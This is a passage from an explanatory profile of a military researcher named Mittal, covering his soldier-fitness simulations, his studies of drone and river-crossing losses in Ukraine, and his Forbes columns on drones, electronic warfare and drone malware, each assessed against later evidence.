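Mittal and Evangelista then put both models into IWARS. Eighteen soldiers attacked a town held by ten defenders, three of them on upper floors. In the first version, every attacker had a fitness score of 420 and an 18-minute two-mile time. In the second, every attacker had a perfect 600 and a 13-minute time, which raised the approach speed from 0.92 to 1.2 meters per second and the short-dash speed from 1.6 to 2.9.

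Over 100 runs of each version, the attackers' average casualties fell from 8.2 to 6.8. The defenders' casualties, about 9 out of 10 in the first version, did not change significantly. The attackers took most of their losses while approaching the town. The fitter soldiers crossed the exposed ground faster, and their better shooting on the way in limited the defenders' fire. The published comparison changed speed and aim together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

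The gain is equivalent to about 8 percentage points of survivability. That is much less than the 26 points that locating radios added in the 2020 raid, but it is better supported because the shooting model came from measurements of real soldiers. It is also close to the upper limit for this scenario, since no ordinary unit is made up entirely of soldiers with perfect scores.

Mittal and Evangelista say the results apply only to this assault. Soldiers defending a fixed position would benefit from better aim but not from greater speed, while a mission with a long approach march would probably show a larger effect. They also left out how fitness interacts with tactics, training and equipment.

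They argue that differences between soldiers will matter more in simulations as unmanned ground vehicles reach the battlefield, because those differences help distinguish people from machines. They write that most current simulations treat soldiers "effectively as robots." Their own simulated assault does much the same, giving all 18 attackers the same weight, load and fitness. It therefore compares two uniform units and doesn't show what happens when one slow soldier holds up the rest.

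Simulations like these are useful for working out the consequences of an assumption, such as whether a tool's benefits justify its weight, before anyone spends money building it. They can also show which assumptions are worth testing in practice. They can't predict how many soldiers would die in an actual battle, and neither study shows that the Army would get the simulated improvement.

### Drones and river crossings in the Ukraine war

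Mittal's more recent papers use records of real losses. In *A quantitative analysis of the effects of drone and counter-drone systems*, Mittal and Goetz (2025) used data from Oryx, a website that counts losses from open sources, to study equipment losses in the Russia-Ukraine war. They found that when one side lost more drones, it became less effective at destroying the other side's ground vehicles.

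This fits the idea that drones find and strike vehicles, and that shooting down drones protects the vehicles. But the finding is a correlation, and the data may exaggerate it. Oryx relies on photographs and video, and drones film many of the strikes. A side that lost its drones might destroy as many vehicles as before but leave less evidence.

Lynch, Dosan and Mittal (2026) used the same source in *Survivability, Lethality, and Mobility Requirements of Military Vehicles Conducting Future Wet-Gap Crossings*. A wet gap is a river or other water obstacle. They took daily reports from the Institute for the Study of War, a research organization, and used language-processing software to score how much each dealt with crossings. They then compared the scores with vehicle losses. Losses of pontoons, the floating sections of military bridges, clustered within two days of major crossings. The scores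 were only weakly linked to total daily vehicle losses, probably because so many of those losses came from fighting elsewhere.

They concluded that an army needs amphibious vehicles to seize the far bank, light vehicles to follow on rafts, and heavy vehicles to cross once there is a bridge. The pontoon finding supports the long-standing view that bridges are vulnerable. The recommended mix of vehicles is based more on military reasoning than on the loss figures.

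The four cadets from Mittal's bridge project are listed first on a related paper, *Designing Military Vehicles for a Battlefield Characterized by Drones*. Ells, Werntz and colleagues (2026) list what a vehicle does at each stage of its job and play through how a drone could interfere. They score each threat for likelihood and severity, then turn the worst ones into design requirements. They apply this method to an autonomous pontoon bridge and find several important weaknesses. The scores depend on how well the designers anticipate a drone operator's choices, so the method is better for getting a team to look for weaknesses early than for measuring their severity.

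## Writing on defense for Forbes and other outlets

Mittal also writes about military technology for general readers. He began writing for Forbes in 2020, according to West Point, but his biographies don't explain how or why he started.

Mittal writes for Forbes as a contributor. Contributors are outside writers, usually with a main job elsewhere, who largely choose their own subjects and publish on the Forbes website with less editing than staff reporters receive. A contributor may know a technical subject better than a reporter would, but Forbes may not have checked the article as closely as its own reporting. The Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press (2025), in *Ukraine, Russia hunt "invisible" fiber-optic drones*, calls Mittal a "Forbes defense correspondent," which sounds like a staff job.

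Mittal's contributor biographies at IEEE Spectrum and AIChE don't list any of his articles. Both give his title as assistant professor, which he held in 2020, so he probably first wrote for these outlets in his early years at West Point, either before he started at Forbes or soon after.

### The August 2024 column

Mittal's best-documented column, *Ukraine Is Now Dominating The Drone And Electronic Warfare Domains*, appeared on August 21, 2024, thirty months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mittal (2024) argued that Ukraine had overtaken Russia in drones and in electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's equipment.

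He began with Russia's earlier lead in both technologies. According to Kyiv Post's summary of the column, Russia used them effectively when it annexed Crimea in 2014, disrupting Ukrainian communications and targeting Ukrainian positions. After the 2022 invasion, it used similar tactics again and made more use of loitering munitions, which are drones, such as the Lancet and the Shahed, that dive into a target and explode. Russian jamming worked well at first but became less effective as Ukraine adopted new equipment and tactics.

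Mittal's main battlefield evidence was Ukraine's attack on the Russian region of Kursk, which had begun about two weeks earlier. Ukrainian troops reportedly first jammed the Russian drones, then sent in their own to find and strike Russian positions, and then moved ground units forward to secure the area. They repeated the sequence as they advanced.

Mittal attributed Ukraine's lead mainly to how it and Russia develop and make equipment. Online.UA's *Ukraine has overtaken the Russian Federation as a leader* gives the fuller summary of his explanation. He cited a finding by the American research organization RAND that Russia takes so long to develop military systems that it struggles to use advances in civilian technology. In Ukraine, many civilian technology companies had switched to military work, and the country had about 200 registered makers of military drones and 50 companies specializing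 in electronic warfare.

Russia had deep experience but a history of trouble with large-scale production. Much of its industry made older systems for export, and most of its units had entered the war with outdated Soviet-era equipment. Western allies were also sending Ukraine new technology, while trade embargoes left Russia short of important supplies despite help from China and Iran.

The argument is coherent, but much of the evidence for it is indirect. The number of companies is weak evidence of how many drones they produce or how well the drones work. The evidence from Kursk covers only the opening weeks of a surprise attack, so surprise may have contributed as much as technology. Mittal also acknowledged that Russian systems were "still powerful and effective," which is hard to reconcile with "dominating" in the title.

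### From a column to "Forbes reports"

Other outlets quickly picked up the column, often without naming Mittal. Kyiv Post and Online.UA credited only Forbes, so their readers could easily have mistaken one contributor's argument for the magazine's own reporting. The defense news site Army Recognition published a text with the same title and much the same wording. These versions all come from one article, so they aren't independent support for its claims.

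Online.UA also left out some of Mittal's caution. He had written that Russia's capabilities had "declined relative to the Ukrainians," which could be true even if Russian equipment was improving, but the site reported that they had "significantly decreased."

A reader might also wonder whether Mittal was speaking for the Army. The author note on a reposted copy of the column lists his West Point job and Reserve rank but doesn't include a statement that the views are his own. The copy may have left out a disclaimer that appeared elsewhere on the Forbes page. Forbes has long labeled contributors' articles as their own opinions, but that label separates their views from those of Forbes and doesn't cover their other employers.

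### Drones that jamming can't stop

While Mittal was writing, Russia was starting to use fiber-optic drones, which would weaken his case. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, dates their first large-scale use to August 2024, in response to the attack on Kursk. Mittal had used that month's fighting in Kursk to show Ukraine's advantage.

Most small attack drones receive commands and send back video by radio, so an enemy can jam the signal. A fiber-optic drone instead uses a thin glass cable that it unwinds as it flies. It has no radio link to jam, so the first step in the Ukrainian method that Mittal described does not work against it.

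About six months into the fighting in Kursk, a Ukrainian mortar commander named Anatoliy told the Center for European Policy Analysis that Russian drone numbers had surged and included "a lot of fiber-optic drones that you can't jam." He said his side had already lost a lot of equipment. He also complained of constant guided-bomb attacks, so drones were only part of the Russian pressure.

On January 25, 2025, Euromaidan Press reported on a column by Mittal about detecting fiber-optic drones. By then both armies were using these drones and looking for ways to detect them. Mittal explained that the drones have to carry a spool of cable, so their propellers must produce more thrust, which makes them louder. The cable is hard to see in ordinary light but reflects infrared.

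A Ukrainian company, Kara Dag, was combining these two clues. Its system used directional microphones to detect the drone's sound. It also swept the sky with infrared lasers and used infrared cameras to detect reflections from the cable. Russia's radio-electronics ministry had asked the country's defense industry for something similar.

The physical reasoning is sound, but Euromaidan Press gives no detection range or success rate for the system, so it is hard to judge how much warning soldiers would get. Even with a warning, they would still have to shoot down the fiber-optic drone, cut its cable or take cover, whereas they can stop a radio-controlled drone by jamming it.

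### Who was ahead in 2025 and 2026

Several assessments from 2025 found Russia gaining or ahead. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* described Ukraine as racing to catch up in fiber-optic drones. In August, Euromaidan Press' *Russia found Ukraine's drone weakness* gave China much of the credit for Russia's fiber-optic drones. Mittal had mentioned Chinese supplies, but mainly to argue that they left Russia with shortages. Both outlets are Ukrainian and have little reason to exaggerate Russian success, which makes their reports more convincing.

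The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) described a wider change. It found that Russia's new drone tactics were giving it "important advantages" and helping its troops advance on key towns. Battlefield air interdiction means striking targets a short distance behind the front to influence the fighting there soon afterward. For three years, air defenses and electronic warfare had prevented both sides from doing this with either piloted aircraft or drones, but Russia was now partly succeeding.

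Russian production had grown too, and Vladimir Putin had made drones a national priority. In September 2025, GZERO Media (2025) reported that Russia was sending an average of about 6,000 drones a month into Ukraine, up from barely 1,000 a year earlier. The increase began almost exactly when Mittal was pointing to Russia's difficulties with large-scale production. These figures seem to cover cross-border attacks more than the small drones used at the front, but they still show that Russian industry could expand faster than his argument implied.

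GZERO Media also wrote that Russia was eroding Ukraine's "early drone advantage," which supports Mittal's view that Ukraine had been ahead. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Polish research center OSW, explains that Ukraine saw drones as a way to make up for Russia's superior conventional firepower, particularly artillery. Ukraine's large drone industry was partly a response to this disadvantage, so its lead in drones didn't mean it had the stronger army.

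By spring 2026 the advantage appeared to have shifted back to Ukraine. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the Institute for the Study of War attributed the shift to Ukrainian drone innovation. The institute's George Barros was more cautious in David Kirichenko's Forbes article *Ukrainian AI Drones Are Tearing Into Russian Logistics*, saying Ukraine appeared to have "a marginal upper hand" in technology and drone innovation. Both judgments come from the same institute, so they aren't independent. But the institute had also reported Russia's gains the year before, so it wasn't simply favoring Ukraine.

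Russia kept improving its long-range drones. In October 2026, *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) described Russian attack drones that carried cameras and used mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another, to strike precise targets in Kyiv. Video of a drone closing in on its target had previously come mostly from small drones near the front. Ukraine could therefore have a slight overall lead in drone innovation while Russia made rapid progress in long-range strikes.

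Mittal was probably right that Ukraine led in drones in mid-2024, and his emphasis on fast innovation has held up fairly well. He was less accurate in treating Russia's production problems as a lasting handicap. His claim about electronic warfare has held up least well, because within months cable-guided drones made jamming less useful.

### Malware in captured drones

In spring 2025 Mittal wrote a Forbes article about Ukrainian drones carrying malware, software designed to cause damage or take control of a device. Ptushkina (2025) summarized the article on April 3 in *Ukrainian drones infect Russian systems with malware*, a Russian-language report for the news site Zerkalo. The report doesn't name him when describing the findings, but *Ukraine’s Trojan horse drones expose Russian operators after capture*, from Euromaidan Press, identifies him as the author and quotes the same details.

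Soldiers on both sides study captured drones and try to reuse them. According to a Reddit post that Mittal cited, the malware could burn out a drone's USB port or stop the Russians from replacing its software. Another version could take over a reused drone and reveal its new operator's location.

Mittal saw this as a cheap way for Ukraine to hinder Russian efforts against its drones, because it needed no "additional physical resources." He suggested that Ukraine might put malware into other electronic equipment if the method worked, and expected Russia to respond with countermeasures and malware of its own.

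The evidence was thin: a social media video and its accompanying post, which were not enough to establish how many drones carried the malware or whether it ever exposed a Russian operator. Ptushkina also notes in her summary that the damage was fairly small, since the malware mainly affected the drone or the computer connected to it rather than the wider network. Russian technicians could limit the harm further by examining captured drones on an expendable computer.

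The column repeats one idea from Mittal's August 2024 column, that Ukraine benefits from its civilian technology companies. But he describes Russia more favorably, writing that Ukraine was using its prewar information technology sector to counter Russia's "advanced military technologies and strong defense industrial base." In the earlier column, he credited Russia with expertise but focused on its slow development, shortages and weak production. He may have changed his mind as Russian output grew, or chosen a different emphasis for a different subject.

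### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

Mittal mentions artificial intelligence only briefly in his August 2024 column. He lists it with autonomy and data science as an area where makers of drones and electronic warfare systems should draw on commercial advances. In his view, Russia's slow development process made that difficult.

Russia has since made progress there as well. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bondar (2026) found that Russia was developing military AI and gradually moving toward autonomous decision-making, particularly in systems used close to the fighting. That doesn't show that Russia has matched Ukraine, but slow procurement hasn't stopped it from developing the technology.

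Mittal's remark was about how armies get access to new technology. In that column he didn't discuss whether a weapon should be allowed to choose its own targets, and the news reports on his two 2025 columns cite no opinion from him on that question.
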